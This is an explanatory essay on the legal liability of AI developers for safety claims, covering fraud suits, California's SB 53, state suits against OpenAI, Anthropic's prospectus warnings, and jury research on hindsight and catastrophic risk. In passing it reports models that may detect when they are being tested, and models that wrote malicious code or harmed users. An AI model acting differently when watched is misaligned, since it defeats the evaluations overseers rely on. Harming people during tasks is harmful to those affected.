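An injured person can sometimes sue over a statement that only somebody else relied on. In one case, several school districts wrote glowing references for an administrator and left out complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old pupil alleged that he molested her there. In 1997 the Supreme Court of California let her sue the districts, although she had never seen the references. The rule covers physical injury, so a patient might be able to use it if the hospital had relied on a false safety report. It wouldn't help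 the trucking company, because the criminal didn't choose the model for its safety.

### What each kind of suit requires

| Ground of suit | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | People the developer meant to influence | A false statement that the developer knew was false or made recklessly, and reasonable reliance on it | Losses from relying on it, and sometimes punitive damages |
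| Negligent misrepresentation | A similar but often narrower group | A false statement of fact that the developer had no good reason to believe, and reasonable reliance | Losses from relying on it |
| Express warranty | Usually the buyer | A statement that formed part of the bargain, and a product that didn't match it | The lost value, and sometimes compensation for injuries |
| Consumer protection (California) | State officials, and private people who lost money because of the practice | A statement likely to deceive ordinary consumers | Penalties for the state; refunds or court orders; damages for some consumers |
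| Securities fraud | People who bought or sold the company's securities | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, and reliance | The fall in price that the truth caused |
| Misleading share offering | Buyers of shares sold in the offering | A false statement, or a missing fact, that mattered to investors | The fall below the offering price |

An express warranty claim doesn't require proof of fault, but it traditionally applies to sales of goods, and a court might not treat a chatbot subscription as a sale of goods. In a securities fraud suit, shareholders often don't have to prove that they read the developer's statement, because courts can presume that they relied on a market price that reflected it.

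State officials have the easiest route, because they normally don't have to show that any particular customer relied on the statement or lost money.

### Fact, promise, opinion and sales talk

A developer that says "We tested the model for cyberattacks before release" is making a statement of fact, which is false if nobody ran the test. The statement can be misleading even if it is literally true, for example if the testers stopped after ten minutes or tested an earlier version. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic defended its record by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. A court could check that claim against the test records. The phrase "strongest safeguards" is closer to sales talk, unless somebody specifies how to measure strength.

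"We will pause if the model reaches level Y" is a promise. Breaking it isn't fraud unless the developer never intended to keep it, so a plaintiff would need evidence such as an internal email saying the company would never really pause. Developers also qualify their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". A customer who had read that could hardly claim the promise was unconditional.

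A developer that says "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is stating an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in an offering document can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. A developer would be at risk if its offering document gave this opinion but left out a warning from its own testers that the model could tell when they were testing it. Investors could sue over the omission without having to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

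Sales talk is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a good example from the founders' letter to investors, which describes Anthropic as a "deeply values-driven organization". OpenAI's claim of "industry-leading age-specific protections" is less clearly sales talk, because a court could compare those protections with its competitors'.

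A court may treat "our model is safe" as a statement of fact rather than sales talk. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the packaging of a golf-training device carried the words "COMPLETELY SAFE BALL WILL NOT HIT PLAYER". The ball hit a 13-year-old boy in the head and damaged his brain. A jury found for the manufacturer, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the Supreme Court of California agreed with the judge that the words were a false statement of fact. A developer could reasonably reply that nobody takes "safe" so literally for a product with millions of uses, but that reply would be much weaker if the developer had said "safe for 13-year-olds".

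### When the safety framework changes

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a promise to pause, which the company described in 2025 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the new version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. The article covers an open letter from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using its safety image to attract investors while weakening its commitments.

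Changing a policy isn't fraud, however. A customer who signed up in 2025 because of the old promise would need evidence that Anthropic didn't mean it at the time. One who signed up in March 2026 couldn't reasonably rely on a promise that the company had publicly withdrawn. A developer faces greater legal danger if an employee repeats the promise after the change, or an old web page still carries it. Any description of the policy has to match the version in force that day. Since July, that has been Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) or a successor.

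SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a changed safety plan, which creates another risk. If a developer changes its plan on 1 March and publishes the new version on 31 March, an executive who says on 15 March that the company follows its published plan may be making a false statement.

The document that contains the promise also matters. On its website, Anthropic lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the framework is the company's plan under SB 53, breaking a promise in the policy might not violate the duty to follow the plan. But the statute's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever the company makes them.

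### California's ban on false statements

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its safety plan. A statement can violate these rules even if nobody relied on it or was harmed by it.

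The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that carelessly overstates its testing can therefore break the law even if it believes what it says.

The statute's penalty applies only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk but wouldn't owe this penalty. The statute's ban on false statements also doesn't cover a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, because that claim isn't about catastrophic risk.

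Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, but a misled customer might try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court let bank customers use it to sue over violations of a federal statute, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that statute. SB 53 preserves existing remedies, which helps the customer's argument. She would still have to show that she lost money, and she couldn't get damages.

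The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, and the company had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's launch report.

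A court could resolve that dispute without deciding whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI's admission might help the company, because a reasonable reading of an ambiguous plan could fall under the good-faith exception. That would be awkward because it would reward unclear drafting. In contract cases, courts often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, and a judge could take a similar approach here.

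The Midas Project could compare two published documents, but a lie about an unpublished test would be much harder to catch. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

States have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, claiming deceptive and unfair trade practices as well as negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

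The complaint also contrasts OpenAI's public statements with what allegedly happened to users. PPC Land quotes the company's website on its mission to ensure that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity", which a judge would probably treat as an aspiration. The internal warnings would be much better evidence, because they could show what OpenAI knew when it made more specific claims.

Eight more states sued in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had added protections for younger users and that no system is perfect. That answer would help OpenAI more if its advertising had also warned customers that the product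 was imperfect.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a similar consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. A state using it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The states also want an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. But the remedy should match the deception, so a judge who found only that OpenAI's advertising was misleading would more naturally order the company to change it.

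These are all allegations so far. Attorneys general have also warned OpenAI that its conduct in the Hugging Face breach may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Anthropic warned in its offering document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and nearly a third of the document's 335 pages described risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

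A company that sells shares in a public offering is liable to the buyers if the offering document contains a false statement that matters to investors, even if the company believed it. The statutory safe harbour for predictions doesn't cover a company's first public offering. Good warnings still help the company, because investors who knew that the safeguards might fail can't easily say that it misled them.

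A warning can mislead if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, which had warned about possible security problems without revealing one it had already found. A developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems therefore shouldn't say only that they could do so. If shareholders sued Anthropic over such a warning, it could respond by pointing to incidents that were already public.

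Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) quotes a more specific warning from a draft. Anthropic wrote that the possibility that models are aware of its tests creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. This warning could protect the company in shareholder lawsuits, but it could also help an injured person who sues for negligence, because it shows that Anthropic knew its tests might miss a danger.

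If the shares fell to $60 because the document had misled investors, buyers who still held all 980 million shares could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Shareholders could have a far larger claim over a false safety statement than people injured by the model, if those people had never relied on the statement. Shareholders have no claim under this rule while the shares are worth more than $83, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day.

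### Lying to a regulator

Suppose a developer falsely tells a federal licensing agency that it has fixed a weakness, and the agency approves the model. People injured through that weakness usually can't sue over the lie itself.

In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients blamed their injuries on bone screws that surgeons had put in their spines. They sued a consultant who had helped the manufacturer get FDA clearance for the screws, alleging that the consultant had lied to the agency about the screws' intended use. They argued that the FDA wouldn't have allowed the screws onto the market without the lie. All nine justices agreed that the claim failed. The majority reasoned that the FDA can detect and punish fraud itself and needs freedom to choose how to do so. It added that state-law suits could lead companies to send the agency many documents it doesn't want.

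*Buckman* may not apply to today's voluntary AI tests, because Congress hasn't created an approval system that a state suit could disrupt. But a victim suing over a lie to the testers would still have to explain how it misled anyone into causing the injury. If Congress created a licensing agency like the FDA, *Buckman* would be a fairly close precedent for blocking such suits. The government could still prosecute the developer, since lying to federal officials is a crime, and victims could still sue for negligence or a defective design.

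The ruling also makes safe harbours riskier for victims. Michigan used to protect makers of FDA-approved drugs from liability unless they had misled the agency. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* stopped patients from using that exception, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four on the question. If Congress gives licensed AI developers a similar protection, it should state explicitly that victims can defeat it by proving fraud.

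*Buckman* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't directly block a suit over a lie to California's emergency office. But the victim would again struggle to show reliance.

### The incentive to stay silent

The objection to all these suits is that they punish companies that try to inform the public, while a company that never mentions catastrophic risk can't be liable for a false statement about it. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence isn't a misleading statement under the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can be.

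A developer's statements about safety can be used against it in court even if they are true. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, and Hindustan Times reports that the nonprofits want to stop further development of the most advanced models. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and they cite executives' warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise executives not to give such warnings publicly.

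The best reply is that legislatures can make disclosure compulsory. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers must also cover how far outside evaluators were involved. Failing to publish them carries the same maximum penalty as lying, so developers can't avoid penalties by staying silent on these subjects. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements should also reassure developers that make honest mistakes.

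Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this. This is plausible for a developer whose records show careful work, but a careless developer's records would mostly help the people suing it. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to come from the most careful developers.

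Compulsory disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to be vague. A developer can report that it "assessed cyber risk using internal and external methods", which is nearly impossible to prove false. It can also redact trade secrets and security details, though it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. A legislature could partly fix this by requiring details that would let a court check the developer's claims, such as which version of the model the testers used, how long they spent testing it and whether the safeguards were on.

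## Who should decide: the arguments and the evidence

A legislature that makes developers disclose more still has to choose who will judge them. Economists were comparing regulation with lawsuits long before AI, and many start from four factors set out by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), he concluded that the existing division between the two was mostly sensible. The law leaves everyday accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier models don't fit this division well, because one model can cause both kinds of harm.

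### Shavell's four factors

Lawsuits work best when companies know more than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use its knowledge to prevent them. A frontier developer knows more about its model than an agency does, though it may not know enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the companies most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that is sure its model won't hurt anyone. An agency that sees every developer's test results might notice that one company's risk estimates are oddly low.

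Lawsuits also deter a company less when it couldn't pay for the harm. A large developer could easily cover the trucking company's $30 million, but not a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Companies also escape paying when nobody sues. Parents can read their child's conversations with a chatbot, but someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Some harms, such as interference in an election, cause no injury that a court can compensate. If victims recover damages for only a quarter of the harm a developer causes, the developer has a quarter of the incentive to prevent it.

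Lawsuits usually cost less to run than regulation, because a court does nothing until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. The saving is large for motorists, because there are so many of them, but small for frontier models, which only a few companies train. A hundred government specialists at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, the same as the trucking company's single loss.

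Shavell's factors therefore favour lawsuits for moderate losses with an identifiable victim and, fairly clearly, regulation for catastrophes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) added that using both is generally better than relying on one.

Suppose ten developers each expect to pay for half of any harm they cause. A basic safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm at each company. None of them would buy it just to avoid lawsuits, because it would save each company only $1.5 million in damages, so the regulator should require it. A stronger safeguard costs another $10 million. It prevents $5 million of expected harm at nine of the companies and $40 million at the tenth, whose model is unusually dangerous. The regulator can't tell which company is the dangerous one, and requiring the safeguard from all ten would cost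 $100 million to prevent $85 million of harm. But the tenth company expects to pay $20 million for the harm the safeguard would prevent, so it will buy the safeguard without being required to.

(This works only if the tenth company knows that its model is dangerous. A company suffering from the winner's curse wouldn't.)

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one system. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until a regulator exists and a useful supplement afterwards.

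### Regulators

A regulator's main advantage is that it can act before anyone is hurt. Weil objects that rules made in advance require some agreement about the size of the risks, and that AI experts disagree so widely that the rules may be too lax or too strict. Lawsuits don't need that agreement, because what a developer pays depends on the harm that occurs. This argument is good for harms that start small, such as fraud, where early cases show how serious the problem is, but it fails for a catastrophe that comes without warning. Weil also argues that once a model is approved, the company has little reason to keep improving it, though a regulator can impose continuing duties, as the EU does.

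Supporters of regulation also point to agencies' expertise. An agency can hire scientists, read classified intelligence about attackers and compare rival companies' models. Weil agrees with his opponents that governments know little about managing AI risk, but he thinks this favours liability, because developers who have to pay for harm will have their own engineers look for the best precautions. But an agency may not need to match those engineers, since a few good scientists with access to the records can spot a badly designed test. Finding independent scientists may be harder, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this as a problem for expert witnesses, and an agency that recruits from the same small group will have the same problem.

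Kevin Frazier, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay against relying on liability so early, wants Congress to set one national policy. He argues that developers sell the same model everywhere and that a small company can't afford a legal department to follow dozens of state laws. Weil replies that negligence has the same basic elements in every state and that strict liability gives companies no compliance rules to follow. Weil seems right about strict liability, but most of the current suits also depend on negligence and design-defect rules, and California's design-defect rules differ sharply from most other states'.

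A single national regulator also gives lobbyists and presidents only one body to influence. That concern is hard to dismiss after the June 2026 suspension, which the Commerce Department imposed without publishing a safety test. Courts are harder to influence because there are so many of them, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Judicial review gives a developer some protection against an unjustified ban, but hardly anyone can challenge an unjustified approval. If an agency approves a dangerous model to please a president, a jury may be the only official body that examines the mistake.

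### Judges

Judicial independence is a better argument for giving federal judges power over halt orders than for trusting courts in general. Federal judges serve for life, and a president can't fire them. But most injury suits depend on state law, many stay in state courts, and most states elect at least some of their judges. Companies that dislike a line of rulings can also ask legislatures to change the law, as they have done for decades under the name of tort reform.

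Judges also explain their decisions, so other developers can learn what the law requires. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants judges to develop negligence law case by case. He would let victims recover for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong. He would also borrow the malfunction rule from products liability, under which a driver whose new car's brakes fail on a dry road doesn't have to identify the faulty part. But judges can develop the law only when cases reach them, and a ruling may arrive long after the developer has withdrawn the model.

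Most judges are amateurs on technical questions. In the 1990s, federal judges had to decide which scientists could testify about whether Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, caused birth defects. One of them, Alex Kozinski, complained that he had to resolve disputes among respected scientists about matters "squarely within their expertise". Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, quote him to show that difficult science is a problem for judges as well as juries. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, but it may be difficult to find one with no ties to any AI developer.

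Courts could also draw on an agency's work. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Products Liability Preemption* (2008) that judges deciding whether federal regulation blocks a suit should ask the agency for its views and check how seriously it considered the risk in dispute. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she took medical products as a model and described a feedback loop in which lawsuits can uncover company documents that regulators never saw, and regulators can then change their rules.

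Even a well-advised judge sees only one case at a time. In *What Juries Can't Do Well*, Hastie and Viscusi borrow an example from Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge. Somebody, probably a child, pressed the bright red stop button on a department store's escalator, and a clerk was hurt. A less visible button would have protected her, but it would also have delayed anyone trying to free a person caught in the machinery, and those people weren't in court. Hastie and Viscusi add that in injury trials, courts see only cases where someone allegedly took too few precautions and an accident followed, not the companies that took the same risk without an accident or those that wasted money on useless precautions.

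The same thing will happen with AI. The engineers who used a model to repair a hospital's computers won't appear at a trial over a worm that the model wrote. This matters most under strict liability, because a developer must pay for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose a model brings the public $100 million of benefits, causes $30 million of harm and earns its developer $20 million. The model is worth having, but its developer would lose $10 million by selling it. Van der Merwe and colleagues take seriously the danger that liability will deter developers from releasing such models. Weil thinks the danger is overstated, because a technology as promising as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm. An agency could count the benefits directly, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency power doesn't require the Secretary to do so.

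### Juries

The traditional argument for juries is that "reasonable care" depends on what people owe one another, which ordinary people can judge as well as experts. A regulator might accept a risk to strangers that the strangers themselves would reject. Hastie and Viscusi object that people overreact to risks that are new, uncertain, highly publicised or outside their control. The risks of frontier AI fit all four descriptions. They expect juries to be especially harsh when nobody could estimate the risk in advance, which is also when it's hardest to choose the right precautions. But jurors aren't obviously irrational to blame a developer for choosing to release a model without knowing how dangerous it is.

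Juries are hard to capture, because nobody knows who will serve until shortly before the trial, and the jury disbands afterwards. Diamond and Salerno's review gives little support to the worry, common in business, that jurors will favour victims and take money from rich companies. In state courts in 2005, plaintiffs won 51% of injury trials decided by juries and 56% of those decided by judges alone. These figures can't prove that juries are neutral, since the parties influence who hears a case and settle many of the obvious ones.

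In experiments, jurors hold a company to a higher standard than a person who behaves the same way, apparently because they expect the company to know more rather than because it is richer. In one experiment, making an individual defendant richer had no effect on liability or compensation. A frontier developer can expect to be held to the higher standard, since it presents itself as the expert on its own models.

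Jurors also try hard to understand technical evidence. Researchers in Arizona filmed 50 civil trials and the juries' deliberations. Jurors could submit questions for witnesses, and they had questions for nearly half of the experts. Only about 6% of these questions concerned the expert's credentials or experience, and most were attempts to follow or test what the expert had said. If jurors can't understand an expert at all, they are more likely to ignore the testimony than to trust it. This could hurt whichever side in an AI case has the more complicated story.

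The more serious worry is that juries can reach different verdicts on similar facts. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026). A different jury might have awarded nothing. Test cases can average out these differences when there are hundreds of similar suits, but after a single catastrophe the first verdict could bankrupt the company before a second jury heard a case.

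### Judging after the accident

Jurors in a negligence case know that something went wrong, but they have to decide whether the defendant's precautions were reasonable given what was known beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator, who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so by Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

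One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard the same evidence at a trial, after a flood in the first winter, and decided whether the city should have hired the operator. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city decided.

Hastie and Viscusi ran a larger study with 277 members of the public and 95 state judges. In their hypothetical case, a federal safety board had ordered a railroad to stop running trains until it improved a section of track. Some participants decided whether to lift the order. Others learned that the trains had kept running and an accident had damaged a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

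| Who decided | Against the defendant's position before an accident | Against the defendant after an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students (drawbridge) | 24% | 57% |
| Members of the public (railroad) | 33% | 67% |
| State judges (railroad) | 15% | 25% |

In a jury of twelve such students, about three would have favoured hiring the operator before the flood, and about seven would have blamed the city afterwards for not hiring one. Warning the students about hindsight made little difference. In one of the trial groups, the judge pointed out the danger and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, and 56% still found the city liable, against 58% in the other group.

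Real trials differ from these studies in ways that could matter. The students decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski admit may have enlarged the effect. In the railroad study, one group decided whether to keep a safety order in force, while the other decided whether to punish the company. The judges had signed up for a course in law and economics, so they may have been more inclined than most judges to weigh costs against benefits. Exxon, which was then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for part of the research. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert rejected Hastie and Viscusi's case for changing the law.

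Hindsight affected the judges too. Their change of 10 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, but Hastie and Viscusi thought it would have been in a larger sample. Both judges and members of the public gave a serious accident nearly double the probability once they knew one had happened. The judges' advantage may have come mostly from applying the strict test for punitive damages more carefully.

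In the figures from before the accident, about 85% of the judges would have lifted the safety board's order and let the trains run. If federal judges decide as these state judges did, the government might often fail to get a halt order under Anthropic's court-first draft.

Some use of hindsight is also legitimate. A flood in the first winter is evidence that floods are more likely than the city thought, though it can't show what the city should have known. Judging with hindsight, which counts as a mistake in these experiments, would also be a mistake in a negligence suit against OpenAI. It might not be one in a design-defect suit, because California's risk-benefit test calls for hindsight.

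### Small chances and large losses

Jurors may also have trouble weighing the size of a risk. The railroad's repairs would have cost $2.3 million. Of the members of the public who read that the accident had done $24 million of damage, 68% wanted to punish the railroad, compared with 66% of those who read that it had done $240,000. By Hand's formula, a company isn't even careless if it refuses to spend $2.3 million to avoid a $240,000 loss.

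In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi gave a series of accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They made especially large errors when the chance of harm was low and the loss was large, as with a catastrophic risk from AI. A sample of state judges was less likely to misjudge the risk or insist on removing it entirely.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi studied how jurors treat companies that analyse a risk and decide that a safety improvement isn't worth its cost. Almost 500 potential jurors considered a car accident that followed such a decision, and a sound analysis didn't reduce the punitive damages they awarded. A developer that rejects a $2 million monitoring system because it would prevent only $800,000 of expected losses has followed Hand's formula, but a written record of the calculation may hurt its case before a jury.

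That could be bad for safety, because developers might stop estimating risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require the estimates and make them count as evidence that the developer wasn't negligent. Viscusi's participants had no defence lawyer to explain why a company should compare costs with risks, so real jurors might be more forgiving.

### How often judges and juries agree

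Experiments with invented accidents can't show how often a real jury would disagree with a judge. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 8,000 civil and criminal cases that juries were deciding in their courtrooms. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judge and jury agreed about who should win in 79% of the injury cases. When they disagreed, the juries were no more likely than the judges to favour the plaintiff. Judges and juries agreed as often in difficult cases as in easy ones, which suggests that they didn't disagree simply because juries failed to understand the evidence. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found essentially the same rate of agreement in criminal trials almost 50 years later.

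In Kalven and Zeisel's study, judges and juries agreed on the winner in 79% of injury cases, well above the 50% expected if both had tossed coins. Replacing the jury with a judge would still have changed the winner in about one case in five. Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges to answer before the jury returned but didn't check that they had, so some judges may have known the verdict.

Agreement doesn't show that either decision was correct. In a study that came closer to testing correctness, independent doctors reviewed 1,452 closed medical malpractice claims. In 73% of the claims, the outcome matched the doctors' view of whether there had been a medical error. In 16% the patient got nothing despite an error, and in 10% the patient got money without one. Most malpractice claims settle, so these figures probably reflect lawyers' predictions about juries more than juries' own decisions. They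 are still relevant because most AI claims will settle too.

None of these studies tested anything as new as a frontier model. *How Judges View Civil Juries* describes a 1987 survey in which judges had less confidence in juries in complex cases, but most opposed limiting the use of juries in highly technical ones.

### Mock jurors and AI

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on AI so far. In it, 199 Americans recruited online each read two of four short accounts of harm involving generative AI. In one account, scammers cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and faked her kidnapping, and her husband paid without checking. Another was about lost data.

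The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the measure used.

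California doesn't let defendants blame the AI, but jurors may do so anyway and then blame the victim more. In a few states, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. There, if jurors put 1% of the fault on the trucking company for poor backups, its award would fall from $30 million to zero.

Blaming the user can be almost as costly to a victim. Suppose the trucking company wins a $30 million award, and jurors put 20% of the fault on the developer and 80% on the criminal, who has no money. If each defendant pays only its own share, the company gets $6 million. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, so the developer owes all $30 million. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They found that explaining such rules to participants, with a calculator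 showing who would pay what, rarely changed how participants divided the fault.

The researchers registered their questions before collecting the data, which makes the results more trustworthy. But their participants read short descriptions without hearing from lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. Real jurors might talk each other out of blaming the AI before assigning percentages of blame.

Most other evidence on AI comes from situations even less like a trial against a frontier developer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment in which potential jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a disease. The jurors were more inclined to find the radiologist liable if an AI system had detected the disease, and less inclined if they saw data on the system's precision. The defendant was a user of AI, but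 jurors might react similarly to a developer that ignored a warning from its own automated tests.

DOAR (2026), a trial consultancy, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service and announced that two-thirds of Americans supported liability for suicides related to chatbots. The survey may help lawyers choose jurors, but it can't predict verdicts, because nobody surveyed had heard the evidence in a real case or the company's defence.

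### When no developer could pay

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion plans a release that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but even if victims could collect everything the developer owned, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million. If a precaution that removes the risk costs $500 million, the developer should take it, but the threat of damages alone won't make it do so. Better juries wouldn't help, because the developer couldn't pay for all the harm even if every verdict were correct.

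One proposal is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer could charge more for weak safeguards, so developers would pay for them every year, not only after a disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this might influence companies more reliably than the distant threat of a lawsuit. But insurers normally cap what they will pay, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge them about the same, which gives neither a reason to improve.

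The available insurance is also far too small. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. That is 0.03% of $1 trillion. If the developer in the example bought $50 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and the premium fully reflected the risk, its expected cost would rise only from $200 million to $250 million, so the precaution would still look too expensive.

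Weil's proposal for punitive damages for near misses depends on a jury's estimate of the chance of an enormous disaster, the kind of judgment Viscusi's participants made worst. A legislature could improve the proposal by having an agency publish the estimate, so the jury would only have to decide who was responsible for the smaller accident and what it cost.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and set up a system to pay victims. Under the current version, the operator of a large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large US reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the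 total is roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that, and Congress has to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

The Act also changes what a court decides. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run, and the court mainly decides whether the accident caused each victim's loss and how large the loss was.

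A similar scheme for AI would have far fewer contributors. If five developers each had to pay up to $10 billion, the fund would cover at most 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Sharing the cost would give developers a reason to monitor one another. Nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but frontier AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, so they may be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their safeguards.

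The liability limit would also weaken developers' incentive to be careful. In the example, the developer's expected payment would fall from $200 million to $10 million, because its rivals would pay most of the fund and victims would bear any losses above it. Nuclear operators have a similar limit, but they also have inspectors on site and can lose their licences. It would be reckless to give AI developers the limit without a regulator that could stop an unsafe release.
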